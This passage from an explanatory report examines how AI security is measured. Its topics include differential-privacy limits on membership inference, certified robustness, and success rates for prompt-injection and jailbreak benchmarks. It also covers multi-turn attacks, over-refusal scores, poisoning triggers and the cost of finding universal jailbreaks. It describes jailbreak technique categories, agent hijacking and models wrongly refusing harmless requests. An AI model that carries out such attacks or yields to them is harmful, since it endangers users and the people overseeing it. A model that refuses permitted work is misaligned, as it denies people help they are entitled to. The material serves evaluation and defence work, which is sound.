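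Membership inference is an attempt to tell D from D′. Suppose D contains a neighbour's record and D′ does not. The attacker studies the trained model and answers yes or no, and S is the set of models that would lead to a yes. If the record was there, the probability of a yes is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability of a yes is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

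true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 1% and negligible δ, an ε of 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 2.7%. With an ε of 8, the same inequality gives a bound of 2,981%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. A second inequality, which comes from applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers, lowers the limit to 99.97%, so the formal guarantee still provides almost no protection.

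| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |

At 2.7%, an attacker who checks 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, would correctly name about three of those 100 and wrongly name nine of the others. The attacker would therefore be right about one in four of the people named, compared with one in ten for random guessing.

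The bound holds even for an attacker who has the model itself, unlimited computing power and every other record in the data. Few real attackers are so well equipped, so an actual attack on a model with an ε of 8 may achieve far less than the bound permits, and only measurement can show how much less.

The guarantee can fail to protect customers if δ is too large or a record is defined too narrowly. A procedure that publishes one customer's full record, chosen at random from 50,000, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. If the insurer treats each claim as a record and protects it with an ε of 1, the ε for a customer with eight claims is 8. An insurer that has promised to protect people should therefore define D and D′ as differing by one person, even though this requires more noise.

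### Why the three bounds have no common scale

The insurer cannot tell which of its models is best protected by comparing a radius of 0.64, a limit of 20 records and an ε of 1. Each number limits a different resource or result, and none shows how much of that resource real attackers have. A smaller problem, which is easy to fix, is that a higher radius means better protection while a higher ε means worse.

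Even one unit can mean different things. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 permits changing a single value by 64% of the full range, or changing all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet photograph by less than half of one brightness level out of 255. For the insurer's claims model, distance depends on how the designer weighs £1,000 on a repair bill against one more previous claim. The changes counted as small will include some that no customer can make, such as a new date of birth, and exclude others that are easy to make, such as a different account of the accident. Increases in ε also weaken protection unevenly. At 1% false positives, doubling ε from 1 to 2 raises the limit by about five percentage points, while doubling it again to 4 raises it by 47.

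The insurer can turn the evasion and poisoning limits into probabilities by making assumptions about attackers. Suppose it believes that 70% of people who try to fool the claims model will make changes longer than 0.64, and that 5% of those who try to poison it can alter more than 20 records. If the claims at stake all have at least this much certified protection, and the model gets them right without an attack, the chance that an attempt succeeds is at most 70% for evasion and 5% for poisoning. For membership inference, the matching figure is the 2.7% from the table, at the chosen false-positive rate. The first two figures depend mainly on the insurer's guesses about attackers, since the proof provides only the thresholds. None of the three accounts for how much harm a successful attack would do.

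### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that current certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". Part of their case is that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right or that nobody has already tampered with the input. If an attacker has altered a photograph enough to fool the model, the wrong answer may also receive a certificate. The model from the previous section that labels every claim "honest" would receive a certificate for every claim at any radius. If 95% of claims are honest, its certified accuracy would be 95%, even though it would never detect a fraud.

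This is a strong objection to trusting the certificate on an individual claim. It is a much weaker objection to comparing defences by certified accuracy, because researchers calculate certified accuracy from test inputs whose true labels they know. A certified accuracy of 64% at radius 1 means the model answers at least 64% of those inputs correctly whatever an attacker does within that radius (apart from the small chance of a misleading vote). The insurer should calculate it separately for honest and fraudulent claims, which would reveal the model that never detects fraud.

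An attacker can also make a kind of change that the threat model doesn't cover. Cullen and colleagues show how much of a certificate in one measure of distance still holds in another. If the attacker may change every value in the input a little, an L₂ radius of R protects against changes of up to R/√d to each value, where d is the number of values. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 protects against changes of just under 3 brightness levels. According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, the usual benchmark for such photographs allows changes of up to 8 levels.

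Shifts and rotations fall outside the certified radius even more easily. A person would hardly notice a typical ImageNet photograph sliding one pixel sideways, but if that changes each of its values by around 0.05, the L₂ distance is about 19, or 30 times the certified radius. The phishing pages in the first section would also be outside any radius that researchers can now certify.

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for weak points, and they advise owners to show them only to people they trust. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead owners to neglect other defences. This prediction is plausible, but they offer no study of owners who did so, and they call for research on what users expect.

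Even so, a proven bound holds against every new attack within its threat model. Cullen and colleagues accept, with reservations, the argument that some protection is better than none. The value of a bound is clearest when compared with defences that have no proof. Talluri, summarising other researchers' work, reports that using a noise-removing network on its own to clean up altered images had looked like a strong defence, but it collapsed once attackers correctly calculated how the network responds to small changes. The certified methods above use similar networks, but their proof does not depend on how the attacker searches. A certificate correctly calculated in 2019 is therefore still valid, even though newer attacks may have left measured scores from that year with little meaning.

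A proof about a formula also may not hold for the program that implements it. Talluri cites a test that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Cullen and colleagues mention attacks on differential privacy that exploit the way computers round numbers. An owner who relies on a certificate should therefore budget for someone to check the code.

Certificates are most useful alongside measured attacks, because true robustness lies between the two figures. The certified figure is a lower bound, and the measured figure is an upper bound because a better attack might do more damage. The gap can be wide. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness was higher than certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 points. The paper attributes the large gap to a cautious bound based on only 200 noisy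 copies. But the gap would also widen because the attacks were designed against a different model, which usually weakens them, and because the paper measured robustness only on inputs that the classifier had got right before the attack. The attacks and certificates also used different kinds of distance, so the two figures are not strictly bounds on the same quantity.

Of the insurer's proposals, differential privacy benefits most from a proof, because ε translates directly into a limit on the attack it is meant to stop. Retraining the claims model against evasion provides no such limit unless the insurer adds smoothing or a similar method. None of the three bounds applies to the email assistant, because a stranger can send it any text and no useful measure of distance separates a harmless message from a hostile one. The closest thing it has to a guarantee is the human check on outgoing mail.

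## Measuring how often attacks succeed

No certificate covers the insurer's email assistant, so someone has to attack it and count the successes to learn how often a hostile email would take control of it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attack succeeds under stated conditions. The conditions need care because changing one can move the rate by tens of percentage points even when the system stays the same.

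### What goes into a success rate

Whoever runs the test chooses the tasks, the attacks, the number of attempts, the person or program that judges whether an attempt worked, and the denominator of the success rate.

The choice of attacks alone can double the measured success rate. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small language model on the same 560 tasks. One tool hijacked the model on 68.75% of the tasks and the other on 33.39%, so a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

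A long list of successful attacks doesn't show that a test was thorough. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and another produced 4,282, but the researchers suspect that many were the same trick reworded. They retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three attacks it had never seen. The most successful of these hijacked the model trained on the larger collection on 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one on 11. Forty tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, although the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four setups. They had also chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rate of 19 in 40 probably overstates the danger on ordinary tasks.

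Testers disagree about what counts as a success. Some count any response to a harmful request other than a refusal, others require a real attempt at an answer, and others require help that would serve the harmful purpose. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports failing to reproduce some published success rates and gives these differing definitions as one reason. With agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending mail, a tester can count every case where the agent abandons the user's task, or only those where the attacker gets what they wanted. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest with a stricter aim, which was to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Across about 272,000 attacks, each of the 13 models was hijacked this way at least once.

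The choice of denominator can affect a success rate more than anything else. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests, gives the totals for a contest in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 157,308 of those, or 2.8%, broke a model's safeguards. But 1,179 participants, or 26%, managed at least one break. Participants also broke 100% of the 24 ranked models, since 0.3% of attempts succeeded against even the most resistant one. The rate per message is the one to use for an insurer worried about one casual troublemaker, while the share of models broken is closer to the situation of an insurer that expects many persistent attackers.

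Two published figures may therefore look comparable when they are not. VentureBeat contrasts a robustness score of 0.963 with an attack success rate of 31.5% for Anthropic's browser agent. The 0.963 came from known attacks on one part of a product, while the 31.5% was a rate per attempt in 129 browser environments, against an attacker that adapted to what the model did. Converting the first figure into a 3.7% success rate would not show that one product is eight times as hard to hijack as the other.

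### Robust accuracy

Researchers who test classifiers usually report robust accuracy rather than an attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within a stated limit, so it falls as more attacks succeed.

If a model labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but only 720 after an attack, its robust accuracy is 72%. The attack's success rate is 20% if the tester divides the 180 labels that the attack changed from right to wrong by the 900 that were right before it. This is the fairest measure of what the attack achieved, but a poor way to choose between models. If a second model labels 500 photographs correctly without an attack and 450 with one, the attack's success rate is only 10%, yet the model mislabels 55% of the altered photographs.

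Most tests use several attacks, and the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose two attacks each reverse 90 of the first model's 900 correct answers, so that its average accuracy under attack is 81%. If both attacks fool the model on the same photographs, robust accuracy is also 81%. If they fool it on different ones, an attacker who can try both will succeed on 180, and robust accuracy is 72%. A careful tester therefore counts a photograph as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every attack. Robust accuracy can then fall but not rise as the tester adds attacks, so a high figure may mean that the model is strong or that the tester tried too few attacks.

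Models must also be compared using the same photographs and the same limit on how much an attacker can change each photograph. A model that resists attacks limited to changing each colour value by 2 brightness levels may fail when the limit is the usual 8. Standard attacks test every model in the same way, but they do not show how well a defence would withstand an adaptive attack.

### Jailbreaks and the Resilience Gap

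A jailbreak test needs a baseline because some models give unsafe answers even to undisguised harmful requests. In October 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons published a benchmark that measures how systems respond both with and without jailbreaks. To build it, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 systems. They kept the prompts that at least two systems answered unsafely, then selected the 75 in each hazard category that the most systems had handled safely. From these, two reviewers chose 24 prompts for each of 11 categories, such as violent crime and privacy, for a total of 264 seed prompts.

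Eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) received the seed prompts as written and again in disguise. The disguises came from eleven known jailbreak techniques, each using a single message. (The benchmark has a twelfth, but Maple and colleagues left it out of the analysis because their automated judge could not handle it.) They then calculated a Resilience Gap for each model:

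Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

Despite its name, the gap measures only a loss of robustness, since nothing in the test involves detection or recovery.

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points, but hardly any of the models had a gap close to that average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one.

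A negative gap could mean that the model has learned to spot jailbreaks, that it did not understand the disguised request, or that the judge did not understand the disguised answer. Maple and colleagues cannot tell from their results which explanation is correct. This matters to a buyer because a model that is safe only because it fails to decode a message may become less safe when its developer improves it. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse harmless requests in an unusual format.

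Success rates also varied widely by technique. Role-play and template jailbreaks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and requests wrapped in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, which mostly alter the wording or encoding of a request or order the model to ignore its rules, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The overall rate of 18.65% is therefore roughly what an attacker would achieve by picking a technique at random. An attacker who had read about jailbreaks would start with role-play and succeed about twice as often.

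Some of the figures rest on very few unsafe answers. With 24 prompts and eight models, each category has 192 baseline answers, so the 1.56% baseline for violent crime comes from three unsafe answers. The automated judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a calibration set, and Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

Even with perfect data, the Resilience Gap can point to the wrong system:

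| | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Resilience Gap | Unsafe answers per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 99% | 89% | 10 points | 11 |
| System Y | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 20 |

X is safer than Y both with and without an attack, even though Y's gap is half as large. Y's gap is small partly because Y already fails so often without an attack. A developer could even shrink the gap by making a model worse at refusing plain requests.

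The benchmark's own results contain a similar reversal. Under attack, unsafe answers about child sexual exploitation rose from 5.21% to 14.78%, a gap of 9.57 points. Those about suicide and self-harm rose from 14.06% to 16.05%, a gap of 1.99 points. The self-harm safeguards failed more often both with and without an attack, but judging by the gap would make them look nearly five times as good.

Maple and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their grades on the rate of unsafe answers under attack, compared with that of a reference model. The gap is still useful for deciding what to repair. Attacks account for 10 of X's 11 unsafe answers, so a defence against jailbreaks is the obvious choice. They account for only 5 of Y's 20, so Y's owner should first work on how Y responds to plain requests. The gap is less useful for tracking progress. It fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark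 to 7.57, but this does not show that models improved, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A 2% rate is therefore a serious problem for an assistant that anyone can write to at any time, even if it sounds negligible for one email.

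Independence means that a failed attempt reveals nothing about the chances of the next one, which is rarely quite true. The Decoder reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from a Gray Swan test of strong prompt injections. They allow a check:

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent | Expected if 37% of cases never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
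| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula fits fairly well at 10 attempts and badly at 100. The last column assumes that every attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the test cases, and that none of these attacks ever works in the other 37%. It fits closely, but a model with two adjustable numbers should come close to three data points, and a smoother spread from easy to hard cases might fit just as well. Whichever model is right, the owner would learn more from a list of the cases where attacks succeeded than from the 4.7% success rate. If those cases all involve the same permission, removing it might help more than retraining the model.

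Success also grows more slowly than the formula predicts when the attacker keeps rewording one idea, as the two automated tools apparently did. It can grow faster when the attacker learns from the replies. The attacker may also practise on other systems, where the owner cannot count the attempts. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's contests also worked on other models. A limit on attempts per account therefore gives less protection than the formula suggests.

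A count of zero successes needs the same caution. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, in which all 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and of equal quality, the owner could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.05%. At a rate just under that limit, an attacker would still have a nearly 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But the emails probably included many copies of familiar tricks, so they provide less evidence than 6,000 independent trials would. They are decent evidence that casual attackers will fail, but weaker evidence about a skilled one.

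The number of attempts also explains some odd-looking results in the tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Nemotron's break rate in the November contest was only 11.4%, but that was per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one break in 15 independent attempts would be 84%, so the number of attempts could account for most of the difference, although the two tests used different attacks. For misuse of chemistry and biology, the tracker gives the chance of a break within one attempt, which was 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A buyer who compared that 1.4% with Argon's 2.3% would be comparing one attempt with 15, and two different kinds of attack.

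Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last for prompt injection, so that result shows no sign of favouritism. The company keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the scores harder to inflate but also harder for outsiders to check.

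### Single messages and conversations

If a model refuses a request, an attacker can also continue the conversation, perhaps by rewording the request or splitting it into parts that look innocent. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. They tried 2,006 single prompts on each model and, on average, about 466 attacks that ran over several turns.

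| Model | Success with one message | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Single-message attacks succeeded almost equally often against the first two models. Over several turns, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often. For eight of the 15 models, the success rates in the two tests differed by more than 15 percentage points, so a buyer who ranked models by the single-message results could easily choose the wrong one for a chatbot that holds conversations.

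Some success rates fell when attackers had several turns. The rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by 34.74 points, and its sister model Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, at 7.89%. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after one, so with the same tasks and equally good attacks, being allowed more turns should not lower the success rate. The two tests probably differed in their tasks or in the quality of their attacks, and Conley and Chang describe the study as comparative rather than causal. For the same reason, some of Gemini's 55-point rise may have nothing to do with the extra turns.

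Nova 2 Lite's first place is also uncertain. Its 3.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is within the margin of error for about 466 attacks on each model, and the true margin of error is probably wider because several attacks took place within each conversation. The gap between either model and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

Attack success rates also depend on how the model is configured. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn success rate of 88.30%, the highest in the study, but the rate fell to about 43% with its reasoning mode switched on. Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and custom instructions that a finished product would have. The insurer can use their results to draw up a shortlist, but it would then have to test its own chatbot in the configuration its customers will use.

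### Counting wrongful refusals

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret without also measuring how much the model still helps honest users. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. The harmful prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the harmless one for the history of that crime.

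Scale AI calculates a risk score and an over-refusal score. For the risk score, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about each harmful prompt to establish whether an answer contains usable help. Three language models answer these questions, and the score is the percentage of questions to which the majority answers "yes", averaged over all the prompts. A risk score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer contained a fifth of what the attacker needed, so it is not equivalent to a 20% success rate. The over-refusal score is the percentage of 500 harmless prompts that the model refuses.

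| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with extended thinking | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the best score from a newer model on Scale AI's chart is 8.24, but the older models still show how the second column can change a decision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score in the table, about three points below OpenAI's o3. However, each score has a margin of error of more than two points, and Scale AI ranks the two models equal first. Most buyers should prefer o3, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts.

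Choosing between o3 and Claude 4 Opus depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a wrongful refusal. Opus's risk score is 8.75 points higher, but its rate of wrongful refusals is 5.53 points lower. Assuming that harm is proportional to the risk score, and that a chatbot receives 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics for every hostile one, o3 is the better choice only if a fully harmful answer is more than 63 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (100 × 5.53 / 8.75). That is surely true of instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but probably not of a rude poem. The calculation leaves out ordinary requests because the harmless prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones, and a model that refuses 7% of those prompts may refuse almost no ordinary requests.

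Agents need a similar check, because a defence can block attacks by preventing the agent from doing its work. Help Net Security gives the example of PromptGuard, a filter that discards any email or document it considers suspicious. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than a rival defence, but the agent it protected completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time. The insurer's proposed mail filter could fail in the same way and still get an excellent score on a test that counted only successful attacks.

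### Poisoning, extraction and membership inference

For the remaining attack classes, it is less clear what counts as one "attempt". To test poisoning, the tester alters some training records, trains a model and measures what the model does. If the poisoning plants a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the claims model label any claim "honest", the success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the answer the attacker wants. The tester should also run the same inputs through a model trained on clean data. If the poisoned model passes 150 of 200 fraudulent claims that contain the phrase, and the clean model passes 30, the poisoning accounts for 120. All 200 results come from one training run, so they are little evidence of whether the attack would work again with different records.

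Poisoning tests often express the attacker's effort as a share of the training data, which can be misleading. Suppose that 50 altered records are enough to plant a trigger in a model trained on 50,000 claims. The tester reports that the attack needs 0.1% of the data. If success depends on the share, an attacker would need 5,000 altered records to poison a model trained on five million claims, and collecting more data is itself a defence. If success depends on the number, 50 records would still be enough, although they would be only 0.001% of the data. A defence built to withstand "up to 0.1%" on the small set could then have been tested against the wrong quantity. To find out which matters, a tester can train models on data sets of different sizes, first with the same number of altered records in each and then with the same share. A report that gives both the number and the share at least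 lets the buyer see the difference.

Model extraction can partly succeed, so testers usually measure how often the copy agrees with the original after a stated number of queries. High agreement doesn't always mean the extraction worked, because a program that labels every claim "honest" would agree with the insurer's model on most claims. Testers should therefore measure agreement separately on claims the original labels doubtful. The test claims should also resemble those the thief cares about, because a copy may be accurate on common claims but useless on rare, expensive ones.

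In membership inference, the cases that matter most are the people an attack can identify with certainty, and overall accuracy doesn't show them. An attack that recognises 1% of the people in the training data with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else is right 50.25% of the time on an equal mix of members and outsiders, barely better than chance. Yet if the training data covered 50,000 customers, it would expose 500 of them. An attack that answers "yes" for 60% of members and 40% of outsiders looks more dangerous because it is right 60% of the time, but each "yes" is doubtful.

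Testers should therefore report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.01%. They can then compare the result with the limit that differential privacy guarantees. Measuring such low rates requires a lot of data. At 0.01%, the insurer would need records from 10,000 people outside the training set to expect one false positive, and perhaps 100,000 for a usable estimate.

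## Measuring what success costs the attacker

Suppose one chatbot always fails at an attacker's first attempt and another always fails at the tenth. If attackers have ten attempts, both chatbots have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as much work to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) uses a similar pair of models to argue that AI researchers should measure this work, as computer security researchers have long done.

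In security research, a system's work factor is the computational effort an attacker must spend to breach it. A 40-bit encryption key has about a trillion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second will find the right one in about nine minutes on average. The same computer would take about five billion trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key. Although an attacker could in principle break either key, only the shorter one is worth attacking.

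Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, because nobody knows what the best attack is. As with any least-effort score, the measured effort is only an upper limit on the least effort an attacker needs.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a processor carries out. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L FLOPs to process L tokens, which are words or parts of words. The total includes the FLOPs used by the model under attack, any second model that writes the attacks, and the model that judges the answers.

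They run each attack for up to ten queries on each of 200 harmful requests. Along the way, they record the average computation spent so far and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. Plotting the share against the computation gives a risk-compute curve, which they summarise with two numbers:

compute to 50% risk = average computation spent when the attack first succeeds on half the requests

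average efficiency = area under the curve / computation spent by the end of the curve

A more robust model has a higher compute to 50% risk and a lower average efficiency. (The second formula gives the average height of the curve, which has no unit. The published values are in risk per trillion FLOPs, so they were apparently also divided by computation.) Average efficiency is useful when an attack never reaches 50% risk. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, neither of two attacks reached that level, but one had seven times the average efficiency of the other and was clearly more dangerous.

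The study covers three kinds of attack. Template attacks disguise the request using stock formats such as role-play. In iterative attacks, a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Gradient attacks use the target's own parameters to calculate which added characters would make a harmful answer more likely. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, and for a version of it with extra safety training. Computation is measured in TFLOPs (trillions of floating-point operations).

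| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, ordinary version | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained | Success within ten queries, ordinary | Success within ten queries, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| Iterative | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient | Not reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

Safety training made iterative attacks 43% more expensive and template attacks 16% more expensive, but it made gradient attacks much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks written in natural language, while gradient attacks add strings that no person would write.

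An attacker who only wants to succeed on half the requests would ignore the new weakness, because templates still reach that rate with 24.5 TFLOPs. By the least-effort definition, the safety-trained version is therefore slightly more robust. "Not reached" also means only that the attack didn't reach 50% within ten steps. Menon and Cheng (2026) gave the same kind of attack 250 steps in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, and the ordinary version might well have passed 50% with that many.

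None of these attacks takes enough computing time to deter anyone. On one graphics processor, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes to run a template or iterative attack on all 200 requests, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Gradient attacks took one to three minutes per request. The models do differ, but a 43% increase in a time of a few seconds makes no practical difference to the owner.

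The compute an attack needs also depends on the size of the target model. For Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to reach 50% risk with gradient attacks rose 20-fold from the 0.5-billion-parameter version to the 7-billion-parameter version, mostly because each step on the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation. For template attacks, which do much less computation on the target, it rose only 2.8-fold.

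An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can run a gradient attack on a small open model and send the result to the target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly with computation and then flattened, so more computation would probably have helped the attacker little, which a single success rate would not have shown.

The absolute figures need some caution because, according to the paper's own formula and text lengths, one call to the judge uses about 30 TFLOPs, more than the 21.2 reported for an entire template attack. The figures also average over kinds of harm. For the safety-trained Qwen model, a template attack took about five times as much compute for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest.

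### The price of a universal jailbreak

Most buyers find dollars easier to use than FLOPs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker must spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a domain. The study, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks.

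The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The software drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. Testing all 1,500 on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

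The main results, from June and July 2026, were as follows:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The attacker's skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The dollar figures come from the random search, so they probably overstate what a skilled attacker would spend on calls to the model.

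The costs also vary by domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so an owner mainly worried about biological weapons would see much less difference between the models than the headline figures suggest.

Timm and colleagues also give a more elaborate formula for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time, gives each a cheap trial, and stops at the first that proves reliable:

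cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

Here c is the average price of one call to the model. The attacker first tries each combination on eight requests, and a share s of the combinations do well enough to go on to a full test on 103 requests. V is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both stages, so V/W is the average number the attacker must try. D corrects for combinations that closely resemble each other.

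For example, suppose a call costs five cents, 10% of combinations pass the trial, and 40 out of 1,000 would pass both stages. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 calls per combination and tries 25 combinations. If D is 1.5, the total is about $33.

D is hard to justify as part of this cost. If 40 of 1,000 combinations work, an attacker who picks at random will try about 25 before finding one, whether the 40 are all different or nearly identical. Similarity matters instead because 40 near-copies are weaker evidence about the true success rate than 40 independent successes, and because the developer may be able to block them all with one repair.

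With this formula, the cost in the four domains other than biology ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. The headline figures of $58 and $278 appear to be the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The assumptions about the attacker matter even more. Without the cheap trial, the median cost across the domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. But Grok remained the cheapest to break, and Gemini the next cheapest, under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the prices.

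### What 1,000 failures prove

The random search never succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no average cost to report. The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut.

If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance of 1,000 failures in a row is 5% when p is about 0.3%, and lower if p is higher, so the tester can be 95% confident that p is at most 0.3%. In general, after n failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3/n. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have to try about 334 combinations on average, at an estimated cost of $14,200.

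This is a lower limit on the average cost of a successful attack, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend. If the true rate were 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 combinations, which would cost around $4,300.

A success rate of 0.3% would still mean that 300,000 of the 100 million combinations work. The search may also have missed a weakness in a particular strategy. The team spread its 1,000 combinations evenly over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 for each. With no success in 43 trials, up to about 7% of the combinations that use a given strategy could still work.

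The $14,200 figure is less certain than the rate. It implies a cost of about $43 per combination, whereas Grok's $58 average works out to less than $4. At Grok's price, the bound would be only about $1,200. The more robust models may be more expensive to run, but Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for both models, with or without the cheap trial, although their formula should give a different result in each case. It is safer to compare the number of combinations an attacker must try: about 16 for Grok, 56 for Gemini, and at least 334 for the other two. That is a 21-fold gap between Grok and the most robust models, compared with more than 200-fold in dollars.

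The rule of three does not apply to the expert's 500 combinations because the expert did not choose them at random. They may still be the better evidence, because the expert's choices worked 77% of the time on Grok, yet the expert found none that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the automated judge missed about a quarter of real successes when checked against human labels, so it could have missed a few universal jailbreaks.

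Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, which do not adapt to the target's behaviour. They left out methods that search against a live model, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated method of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The $14,200 bound does not measure what that method would cost.

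The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, collection of techniques and test requests. Someone starting from nothing would have to build or obtain all of these. Timm and colleagues therefore present the figures as a comparison of difficulty, not as the price an ordinary attacker would pay.

### Time to first success

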